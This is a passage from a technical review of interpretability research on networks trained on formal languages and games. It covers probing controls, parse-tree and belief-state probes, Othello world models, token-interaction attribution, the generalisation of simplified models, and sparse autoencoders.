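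Another common check is to run the probe on a network with random weights, as in the dead-salmon test. Hewitt and Liang put untrained recurrent layers on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly using this untrained network and 96.6% using ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained layers make individual words easy to recognise, while a probe on the trained layer has to rely on something that ELMo learned.

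Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but critics dispute the method behind selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is trivial memorisation and unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In a control task, the word always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.48% of the random tags right. It ranked worst by selectivity among the probes compared, although the paper's other evidence pointed to the opposite ranking. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measures how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final score.

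The original control task is too easy for formal languages, because a language with four brackets has only four random labels to memorise. Position is a more likely shortcut, since depth and place in the tree both vary systematically along a string. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position, although it studies language models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning recovers the right answer when patched into another run. Early states do this more often than late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that uses only position should do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on one model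 and 0.263 on the other.

### Reading parse trees from hidden states

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed the grammars in *Physics of Language Models* to be too hard to parse from a few neighbouring tokens. The grammars have seven levels, from a root symbol at level 1 to the tokens at level 7. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, so a string can have up to 729 tokens. In the five hard grammars, every level below the root has only three symbols, which makes short stretches of text ambiguous. For example, one grammar has the rules 8 → 3 3 1 and 9 → 3 3, so `3 3 1` could be a complete 8, or a complete 9 followed by the start of another symbol.

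The researchers trained networks of about the size of GPT-2 small on 4.9 billion tokens from each grammar, without showing them any trees. They then trained a probe to name the symbol above token i at each level:

- G_i = Σ w(i, k, r) · f_r(E_k), summed over positions k and 16 "heads" r

Here E_k is the hidden state at position k in the last layer, and each f_r is a linear function. The weights w depend on the positions but not on the tokens. The probe has to combine positions because the first token of a string often doesn't determine which symbols are above it. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the hardest grammar, in percent.

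| Network | Level 6 (just above the tokens) | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 (just below the root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT with fixed uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa, trained to fill in masked tokens | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

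The random network is a baseline for the other rows. At level 2, the probe gets 68.6% from this network, which has learned nothing, while guessing among the three symbols would get about 33%. Position probably explains much of the difference. Three of the root's four equally likely rules begin with the symbol 20, so a probe that always answers "20" near the start of a string is usually right. At level 5, where position helps less, the gap between trained and random networks is nearly 50 percentage points.

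Allen-Zhu and Li also probed for boundaries, the tokens at which a subtree ends. At level 2 the probe was 99.7% accurate on GPT-2 and 99.4% accurate on the random network. A typical string has about 250 tokens and only two or three level-2 boundaries, so answering "no boundary" every time would be about 99% accurate. At a level near the tokens, where boundaries are common, the probe was 100% accurate on GPT-2 and 91.7% accurate on the random network.

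A probe that combines hidden states from the whole string might do some of the parsing itself. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a probe that could read only the hidden state at a subtree's last token, or that state and its immediate neighbours. They report that it still identified the subtree's symbol accurately in the GPT models, though not near the root in DeBERTa. This is stronger evidence that the GPT models, rather than the probe, had assembled the information.

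Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that the networks approximate dynamic programming, the textbook method for parsing such grammars. This method fills in a table that records which symbols can generate which stretches of text. If b can generate tokens 1–5, c can generate tokens 6–9, and the grammar has a rule a → b c, then a can generate tokens 1–9. To add this entry at token 9, the algorithm has to look up what it stored at token 5. In the trained networks, tokens at the end of a subtree did attend more strongly to the ends of adjacent subtrees, even after the researchers subtracted the average attention for each distance.

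Their network with uniform attention complicates this argument. Each of its eight heads averages over a fixed number of previous tokens (1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255), so it can't direct attention to boundaries. Yet the probe recovered the tree from it as accurately as from almost any other network, and it predicted tokens in the hardest grammar better than standard GPT-2, with a KL divergence from the true probabilities of 0.00112 against 0.00455. A network can therefore encode the tree without the attention pattern, just as the Dyck networks of Wen and colleagues could work without stack-like attention. Allen-Zhu and Li call it nearly impossible to identify which version of dynamic programming a network uses. The uniform network's results also raise the question of whether the attention pattern is good evidence for any version.

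### Looking for the numbers an algorithm computes

A more specific hypothesis is that the activations contain the intermediate results of a particular algorithm. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, tested this for the inside-outside algorithm, which computes probabilities for PCFGs. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that symbol A generates words i to j:

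- α(A, i, j) = Σ Pr[A → B C] · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j), summed over B, C and the split point k

For example, if a noun is "time" with probability 0.1, a verb is "flies" with probability 0.05, and a sentence consists of a noun and a verb with probability 0.8, then the inside probability of a sentence for "time flies" is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004. The outside probability β is the probability that the grammar generates the words around the span, with A in the span's place. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities gives the probability that the grammar generates the whole sentence with A covering exactly that span.

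Zhao and colleagues first proved that a transformer can run the algorithm, using one attention head per layer for each grammar symbol. A grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, has 1,600 symbols. For 25-word sentences, the network would therefore need 1,600 heads per layer, about 50 layers and 80,000 dimensions, while BERT has 12 heads per layer, 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Keeping only common symbols and compressing their probabilities reduced the number of heads to 15. This lowered the parsing score (F1, where 100 is perfect) from 75.9 to 68.2, compared with under 40 for a trivial parser that always branches to the right.

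They also proved that the algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss for predicting masked words in text from a PCFG. Training a network to minimize this loss can therefore push it toward the algorithm, but any other procedure that computes the same word probabilities has the same loss.

Zhao and colleagues trained masked language models on artificial text from the English grammar. Earlier work had suggested that probes on BERT find parse trees partly through the meaning of words, a clue that the artificial text largely removes. Probes recovered approximate parse trees and the span probabilities that the inside-outside algorithm computes. The researchers infer that the models are biased towards this algorithm, but the probabilities are properties of the text and its grammar, so a network could also encode them without using the algorithm.

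These findings seem to conflict with DeBERTa's poor results near the root in Allen-Zhu and Li's test, since DeBERTa was also trained to fill in masked tokens. The grammars may explain the difference. The English sentences average about 25 words and are much less ambiguous than Allen-Zhu and Li's longer strings. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a network can often predict a masked token in those strings from about 20 neighbours and has little need for the top of the tree.

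### Belief states

In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random from step to step and determines the probability of each token. The best possible predictor keeps a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Take a model with two states. State A emits 0 with probability 3/4, state B emits 1 with probability 3/4, and after each token the state switches with probability 1/4. At the start, both states are equally likely. After a 0, the belief changes in two steps:

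1. Weigh each state by how well it explains the token. This gives 1/2 × 3/4 for A and 1/2 × 1/4 for B, so A now has probability 3/4.
2. Allow for a switch. The probability that the next state is A is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8.

A second 0 raises the probability of A to 2/3, while a 1 instead lowers it to 3/7.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs about the hidden state. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one of the hidden Markov models the possible beliefs form a fractal. The linear map recovered that fractal from the residual stream.

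In the two-state example, finding the belief with a probe would reveal little. The probability that the next token is 0 equals 1/4 plus half the probability of A, and any network that predicts well must encode that number to produce its output. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process in which different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. It repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Once the position in the cycle is known, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but both are needed to predict the third. The researchers could still recover the beliefs, but only by combining activations from several layers. A probe of the last layer alone would have missed distinctions that the network made earlier.

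### How networks come to parse

In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) studied how networks learn a grammar during training. They generated random grammars whose rules produce two or three symbols, and trained networks to identify the symbol at the root of each sentence's parse tree. They propose that networks learn from correlations between the root and short groups of adjacent tokens. Pairs with the same parent correlate with the root in the same way, so a learner can group them, treat each group as a symbol, and repeat the process one level up.

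Their theory predicts how many sentences this takes:

- P ≈ (p² / 2)^(1 − L) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L − 1)

For a grammar with v symbols per level, where each symbol has one two-symbol rule and v three-symbol rules, the required amount of data is predicted to grow as v². If a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are valid and there are three levels, it is predicted to grow as v⁵. The learning curves of convolutional networks matched both predictions, and those of transformers matched the first. This supports the idea that the networks rely on local correlations, but the evidence is the amount of data they needed, and another procedure that exploits the same correlations might need just as much.

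Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, studied strings of four tokens. The root produces two hidden symbols, and each of these produces two tokens. The network must predict the last token from the other three. When each symbol had many possible rules, the network learned in two stages. It first learned to use the third token, which has the same parent as the last, in a time proportional to the number V of symbols. It learned to use the first two tokens only after a time proportional to V³. With few rules per symbol, it learned to use all three tokens at once, in a time roughly proportional to √V.

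Allen-Zhu and Li's probes also improved from the bottom of the tree upwards. Early in training, their accuracy on the hardest grammar was 99.5% for the symbols just above the tokens but 68.7% for those just below the root, almost the same as for a random network. Accuracy just below the root later rose to about 86%.

The plateau between the two stages could be a useful test for probes. While the loss is flat, the network predicts the last token about as well as it could from the third token alone, so it makes no effective use of the first two. If a probe finds the hidden parent of the first two tokens then, it has found information that doesn't yet help the network's predictions. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta measured only loss, so they did not run this test.

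### Known variables that probes missed

A probe can also fail on a network that has learned the task. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues trained two transformers on pairs of logical expressions with the same truth value, such as `(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)`. One predicted the next token and the other filled in masked tokens. A probe then used the activations for two new expressions to predict whether their truth values matched.

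The simplest probe was 98.8% accurate on the next-token model but at chance, with 50.1%, on the masked model. Letting the probe choose which positions to read raised its accuracy on the masked model to 63.8%, and extra linear layers raised it to 83.4%, while probes on random networks stayed at chance. Yet the masked model was right 95.4% of the time when it had to fill in a blank whose correct value depended on the expression, so the simple probe had missed an ability that the model had. The probe may still have been right about the activations it was given. It was run on each expression by itself, and the model might finish evaluating an expression only when it has a blank to fill.

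The same study contains a false positive from natural language. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent, but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because she may not know that they are the same man. Probes on GPT-2 and BERT distinguished the two kinds of sentence pair perfectly, apparently by recognising verbs such as "wants". When Wu and colleagues put a verb of each kind into every sentence, accuracy fell to 50.4% and 51.0%.

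The best-known case of a missed variable comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white pieces and flip the opponent's pieces they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT model on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board. The rules determine the board after every move, so the researchers could label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabeled more than 20% of squares, not much better than on a random network. Nonlinear probes mislabeled as few as 1.7%, and the researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

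In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then reached about 99% accuracy in the later layers. The network had already stored the board linearly, but the earlier labels did not match its encoding.

The earlier linear probes failed because whether a piece is black or white depends on the product of two numbers. Let m be 1 for the mover's piece and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A piece is black if m · t = 1 and white if m · t = −1. If the network stores m along one direction, that direction points towards "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's, so the two cancel over a whole game. A linear probe can't fix this even if it also has access to t, because it can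 add m and t but can't multiply them. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, so some of its success came from its own calculation, which is the problem that worried Hewitt and Liang.

Both Othello studies also intervened on the activations. Li and colleagues changed them until their nonlinear probe decoded a different board, and the model's predicted moves mostly became the legal moves for that board. Nanda and colleagues achieved similar changes just by pushing the activations along their linear directions. These interventions showed that the model uses its representation of the board, which control tasks and random networks could not have shown. However, the nonlinear intervention worked without revealing that a simpler, linear description existed.

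The same mistake is easy to make with brackets, because a linear probe for nesting depth could do badly on a network that stores only depth divided by the number of tokens.

### Interactions between tokens

Attribution methods normally give each token a separate score, which can't express a rule about pairs, such as that an opening bracket needs a partner. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested methods that score pairs of tokens. Unlike Hao, who set the weights by hand, they trained small LSTMs to distinguish grammatical strings from slightly corrupted ones until they made no mistakes on training or test data. They used three languages:

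- strings whose first two symbols are identical (the identity rule);
- Dyck-2;
- palindromes, with separate symbols for the second half.

They expected the highest interaction scores for the pairs of tokens that the grammar links. For each token in such a pair, they ranked its interaction scores with the tokens of the string from lowest to highest, then divided its partner's rank by the highest possible rank. The average is 1 if the partner always has the highest score and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

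The methods differ in how they measure an interaction. Group ablation removes both tokens and records the change in output. The Shapley interaction index measures how much the effect of one token depends on the presence of the other, averaged over all subsets of the remaining tokens. The Shapley–Taylor index is a variant. Archipelago first groups tokens that interact, then measures the output when it keeps only one group. Integrated Hessians use second derivatives of the output, averaged along a path to the real input.

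All of these methods need a baseline, something to put in place of a removed token. The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of method:

| Method | Identity rule, zeros | Identity rule, grammatical samples | Dyck-2, zeros | Dyck-2, other bracket type | Palindromes, zeros | Palindromes, grammatical samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 1.000 |
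| Shapley index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.472 | 1.000 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.472 | 0.999 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.439 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.505 | 0.693 |

A baseline of zeros, a common default, did badly almost everywhere. The best baseline for Dyck-2 replaced each bracket with its counterpart of the other type, such as `(` with `[`. This requires knowing the language's structure in advance, so it is little use on an unknown task. Sampling replacements that fit the remaining tokens scored nearly as well, with 0.989 for the Shapley index and 0.991 for Shapley–Taylor. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail, but each was perfect on the identity rule with one baseline, which for Archipelago was samples of corrupted strings.

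A network could reach perfect accuracy on Jumelet and Zuidema's Dyck-2 task without matching any brackets, although they argue that perfect accuracy requires relying on the grammar's rules. They corrupted each string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so two counters could detect every corrupted string.

The perfect scores suggest that the network did more than count. In `()()`, the first bracket's partner is the second token, but a network that only counted would treat the two closing brackets as interchangeable. Swapping bracket types would then give the same score to the first bracket's pairing with either closing bracket, so its partner could not reliably rank first. Since some methods found the right pairs in this network, the poor results of others are evidence against those methods. But group ablation and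 the Shapley indices use only the network's outputs, so they would give the same scores to any two networks that respond identically. They recovered the dependencies that the network's outputs reflect, but did not show how the network computes them.

In a larger test, Jumelet and Zuidema used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, which had been further trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word on which it grammatically depends. Group ablation with the model's padding token as the baseline scored highest, at 0.757. A baseline of zeros, which had done badly on the grammars, scored 0.746 with the Shapley index and 0.741 with Shapley–Taylor, better than replacements sampled from English text. Many words depend on a neighbour, so a method that simply favoured neighbouring words might also score above 0.5.

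Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations for the lower scores on RoBERTa. Success on formal languages may not predict success on language models. Alternatively, the methods may work on RoBERTa too, but the model may use grammatical dependencies less than expected. They found only a weak correlation (0.14) between how well the methods' scores matched a sentence's dependencies and RoBERTa's judgement of the sentence. Without knowing which dependencies RoBERTa uses, they can't tell which explanation is right.

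## Simplified explanations tested on unseen inputs

An explanation of a network can be shown to be wrong if it predicts the wrong output, even when nobody knows how the network works. Researchers often simplify a network's activations by plotting them along the few directions that matter most numerically, or by sorting them into clusters, and then describe the algorithm they see. This assumes that whatever they left out is unimportant. To test that assumption, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, removed those details from the network, ran the simplified version, and compared its outputs with the original's.

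The original network's outputs serve as the right answers in this comparison, so the researchers don't need to know the true mechanism, but they do need ground truth about the data to tell which inputs are new.

### Three ways to simplify an attention head

The researchers trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10). The networks seemed to work like the hand-designed one described earlier, although Wen and colleagues proved that they didn't have to.

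The second layer's head, which attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, gives each token a query vector and a key vector, each with 32 numbers. Its attention score for two positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks directions by how much of the keys and queries they account for. The researchers kept the first few and discarded the rest.
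- k-means clustering sorts similar vectors into groups. The researchers replaced each key or query with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position and leaves the vectors alone.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings, but one-hot attention requires no data. They then compared each simplified network with the original on test sets of 20,000 strings. A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, so `([])[]` and `[()]{}` have the same structure.

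| Test set | What is new | Original network's accuracy | SVD and clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | bracket types only | perfect | close match | close match |
| Unseen structure | order of opening and closing brackets | nearly perfect | poorer match | close match |
| Unseen depth | nesting deeper than in training | about 75% | poorer match | slightly more accurate than the original |

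With only four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD version made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of the seen structures. On unseen structures it often disagreed with the original, which still got almost everything right. Anyone who judged the network by its four-dimensional version would have underestimated how well it generalises.

Formal data made this comparison unusually exact. A short program can calculate a test string's depth and check its structure against every training string. The researchers could also change the bracket types while keeping the structure fixed. With ordinary text, a test sentence that isn't in the training data may still closely resemble one that is.

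### What a few dimensions leave out

An invented example shows how a minor direction can matter. Suppose a query is (5, 1) and two keys are (5, 1) and (5, −1). The scores are 26 and 24, so after exponentiation the first key gets about 7.4 times the weight of the second. The second coordinate accounts for only 4% of each vector's squared length, but without it both scores are 25 and the head can't distinguish the keys, which matters only when both appear in the same input.

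In the bracket networks, one of the strongest directions encoded the parity of the depth (whether it was odd or even). Parity is useful because the head must look back an even number of positions to find the last unmatched bracket. After `([()`, the only opening bracket at an even depth is `[`, so parity is enough to find it. After `([{({}`, the `[` is at depth 2 and the second `(` is at depth 4, so parity can't distinguish them. The network must attend to the `(`, which requires a finer distinction between depths.

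On unseen structures of up to 32 tokens, the simplified networks' attention tended to land an even number of positions before the original's. On deeper strings, an eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. At shallower depths, it and the original made similar errors, choosing brackets two levels too high or too low. The simplification therefore helped explain the original's mistakes only at familiar depths.

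One-hot attention errs in the other direction. In deep strings, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the highest score but spreads too much weight over others. For example, if `(` gets 40% of the weight and two `[` brackets get 30% each, the network may predict `]`. One-hot attention puts all the weight on `(` and predicts `)`. A researcher relying on it would therefore expect the network to handle deep nesting better than it does.

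The result on unseen structures partly reflects the difficulty of the strings. The researchers also tested a fresh random sample from the training distribution, and the results almost matched those on unseen structures longer than 32 tokens. Nearly every string in that sample had a new structure, because the number of possible structures grows so quickly with length. Without a depth limit, 40 brackets can form about 6.6 billion structures. Strings with repeated structures had at most 30 tokens and were probably easier. An ordinary held-out test could therefore have exposed this failure. The depth test is a clearer case of generalisation, since the training strings contained no brackets at those depths.

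### From brackets to Java

To see whether the problem occurs in more realistic data, Friedman and colleagues trained character-level transformers on about 202,000 Java functions with a nesting depth of at most three. These networks had four layers with four heads each. They reduced the keys and queries of one head at a time and checked whether the network still predicted the same next character, counting only characters that the original network predicted correctly.

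Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on unseen Java functions. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification (p ≤ 0.005), although the test used only three trained networks. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no discernible gap overall.

The researchers suggest that bracket types are easier to guess from context in real code, which has only three types and many other clues. In Dyck-(20, 10), a head that attends to the wrong bracket will usually predict the wrong type. Their analysis of closing brackets alone supports this explanation. In that analysis, agreement did fall on deeply nested functions, and the gap was somewhat larger when they randomly reassigned the bracket types and added more types.

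The gap between languages also depended on the kind of character, and was larger for closing brackets and words that had already appeared in the function. It was smaller for whitespace and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text. The most sensitive head seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and promotes what came next. If a function contains `counter` and later `coun`, such a head helps the network predict `t`. When the researchers kept 16 of this head's 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on a new language.

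The copying mechanism evidently used more dimensions in unfamiliar languages. The cause is harder to identify than it was with brackets, because a new language changes keywords, naming habits and punctuation all at once.

Some kinds of new input produce no gap. On SCAN, the command-translation task mentioned earlier, Friedman and colleagues tested new combinations with "jump", a verb that appeared only by itself in training. The simplified networks matched the original as closely as they did on familiar commands, perhaps because the original represented "jump" much like other verbs. Longer commands produced a small but consistent gap.

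### Fitting the simplification to wider data

Friedman and colleagues point out that these gaps might shrink if researchers fitted the simplification to a wider range of inputs. Adding deeper strings would plausibly help with depth, because clustering replaces a key at depth 15 with a centre fitted to depths of at most 10. The suggestion is less convincing for unseen structures, because the fresh sample from the training distribution showed the same problem as the long unseen structures.

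Their other explanation is that a network may represent an important feature only weakly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that perfectly learned both an easy and a hard property of its inputs. The easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, and the hard one about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar test in which keeping two principal components preserved the easy property perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four. Broader data would not solve this problem if the hard property still explained little of the variance.

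The keys of larger language models also look simple. *Loki* (2024) reports that a small share of the dimensions explains 90% of the variance in the keys across several data sets. But this doesn't show that a model can do without the other dimensions. In *Q-First* (2026), reducing a model's query and key matrices from 1,024 dimensions to 48 increased its prediction loss by 1.92 bits per byte, and reducing them to 512 still increased it by 0.15. The figure of 48 matched a standard estimate of how concentrated the matrices were.

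Later work on pretrained models tested a related simplification, removing whole components. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then removed half of its attention heads in 12 ways. On ordinary test sentences, every reduced network was within about three percentage points of the full model. The researchers also used sentences designed to defeat shortcuts, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the actor ran. On this type of sentence, the reduced networks' accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

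Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how many components they had to keep to match the full model's accuracy. As BERT learned to handle the difficult sentences, this number stayed roughly constant for ordinary data but rose sharply for difficult or mixed data. An explanation that covers more inputs may therefore need to be more complex.

An explanation can also be less accurate on a wider range of inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote several versions of each task, such as sentences with two or three people, then found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One task lists which object is in which box and then asks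 about a box. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. In Qwen, a circuit fitted to questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Next, they fitted one circuit in Llama to an equal mixture of box questions and additions. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuit fitted to each task alone. Those separate circuits scored only 0.12 and −0.17 on each other's task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 98% were also in one or both of the separate circuits, so it had apparently combined two mechanisms. A researcher who saw only its high scores on both tasks could easily conclude that it was a single general mechanism.

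Results on formal languages are more encouraging. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and converted them into programs, which they simplified using inputs of up to 150 tokens. They counted a conversion as successful if the program matched all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. Among networks that generalised to the longer inputs, conversion succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed for every task and language on which the networks did not generalise.

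For Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of four, their program averages over all tokens so far, including a special starting token. It allows another opening bracket if

- (share of opening brackets) − (share of closing brackets) < 4 × (share of starting tokens)

The single starting token's share shrinks as the string grows, just as each bracket's share does. It therefore provides a scale that lets the same rule work at any length.

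When the researchers fitted programs only to training lengths, they could also convert some of the networks that failed on longer inputs. But those programs might not match the networks' behaviour beyond the training lengths, so they couldn't explain the failures. Fitting to longer inputs as well solves this problem up to 150 tokens, but it means the 90% match was not a prediction about a new range of lengths. Researchers who want to predict behaviour in an unfamiliar situation may not have examples of it to fit.

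### Explanations that predicted behaviour on new inputs

Some explanations have passed this harder test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. They examined how one of these networks predicts whether a list ends with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a second head switches on if the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

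This explanation implies that the network will make two mistakes. Extra opening brackets in a comment before the list should raise the average and make the network predict `]]` for a flat list. A very long list should lower the average, so the network predicts `]` even when the list is nested. Both mistakes occurred. The second also occurred in the complete network, before the researchers removed anything, and in ordinary dense models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted the network's failures, whereas one-hot attention on Dyck strings had hidden a failure.

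In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly. They used interchange interventions to locate a variable the model needs for the task. Given a new prompt, they copied the activations for that variable into prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the proposed algorithm implied, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

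Of the methods tested, this one performed best on 8 of 10 kinds of altered prompt, including misspellings, rephrased questions and names from another language. When the names in the IOI task were changed, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence in its first output tokens. Linear maps can therefore find variables that remain useful when the names change, unlike the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues.

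The method predicts only whether an answer will be right, which is less than Friedman and colleagues required of their simplified networks. Some activations in the early layers passed nearly all the intervention tests on familiar prompts but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

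## Sparse autoencoders on formal languages and board games

Probes and interchange interventions require a researcher to name a variable in advance, such as nesting depth. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when they don't know which variables to look for, which makes the results harder to check. A grammar or board game helps because it supplies a list of properties that a good SAE might be expected to find. SAEs trained on networks that model formal languages or board games contain latents that closely match known properties, but in the main study of formal languages, changing those latents had no visible effect on the network's output.

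### How an SAE learns its latents

In full, an SAE's encoder and decoder are:

- z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. There are usually more latents than dimensions, so without a further constraint an SAE could copy x without separating anything. In the standard version, training therefore minimises

- ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

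averaged over many activations. The second term is the L1 penalty, which adds up the latents (they are never negative). A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate copy. The columns of W_dec normally have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

The L1 penalty also makes active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. If one latent should have the value 10 and λ is 2, minimising (10 − z)² + 2z gives z = 9. The top-k rule avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty, keeping the k largest latents for each input and setting the rest to zero, but it gives simple and complicated inputs the same number of latents. Gated SAEs instead calculate separately which latents to switch on and how strong to make them.

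### Latents that match the grammar

Menon and colleagues trained two-block transformers on three PCFGs: Dyck-2, arithmetic expressions, and a small fragment of English with six parts of speech and ten words for each. More than 99% of the strings each transformer generated were valid. The SAEs took the first block's output as input.

In the arithmetic language, operators come before their arguments and take one, two or three of them. Parsing it requires only a counter that starts at 1. An operator with n arguments adds n − 1, a digit subtracts 1, and the expression is complete when the counter reaches 0. For example, if an expression consists of a two-argument operator, the digit 3, a one-argument operator and the digit 7, the counter goes to 2, 1, 1 and then 0.

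The researchers inspected the latents by hand, proposed an explanation for each, and calculated how closely its activation followed the explanation. Some of the results were:

| Language | When the latent is active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | nesting depth is 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Dyck-2 | no brackets of one type are open | 0.925 |
| Arithmetic | exactly one more expression is needed | 0.972 |
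| English | adjectives | 0.985 |
| English | verbs | 0.964 |
| English | adverbs | 0.999 |

They also found Dyck-2 latents whose value at an opening bracket determined their value at the matching closing bracket. These matches are impressive, but most of the SAEs behind them were hardly sparse. All the latents in the table except the arithmetic one come from SAEs with 1,024 latents, of which up to 128 could be active at once, as many as the activations have dimensions.

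The results also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the SAEs. They replaced the first block's output with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the percentage of generated strings that were still valid. The columns below show which quantities they normalised.

| Language and sparsity rule | None | Input and decoder | Input only | Input and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, L1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
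| Dyck-2, top-k | 49.27 | 3.48 | 50.02 | 0.06 |
| Arithmetic, L1 | 33.31 | 6.50 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Arithmetic, top-k | 99.88 | 69.14 | 99.76 | 0.0 |
| English, L1 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| English, top-k | 92.46 | 50.12 | 80.79 | 0.37 |

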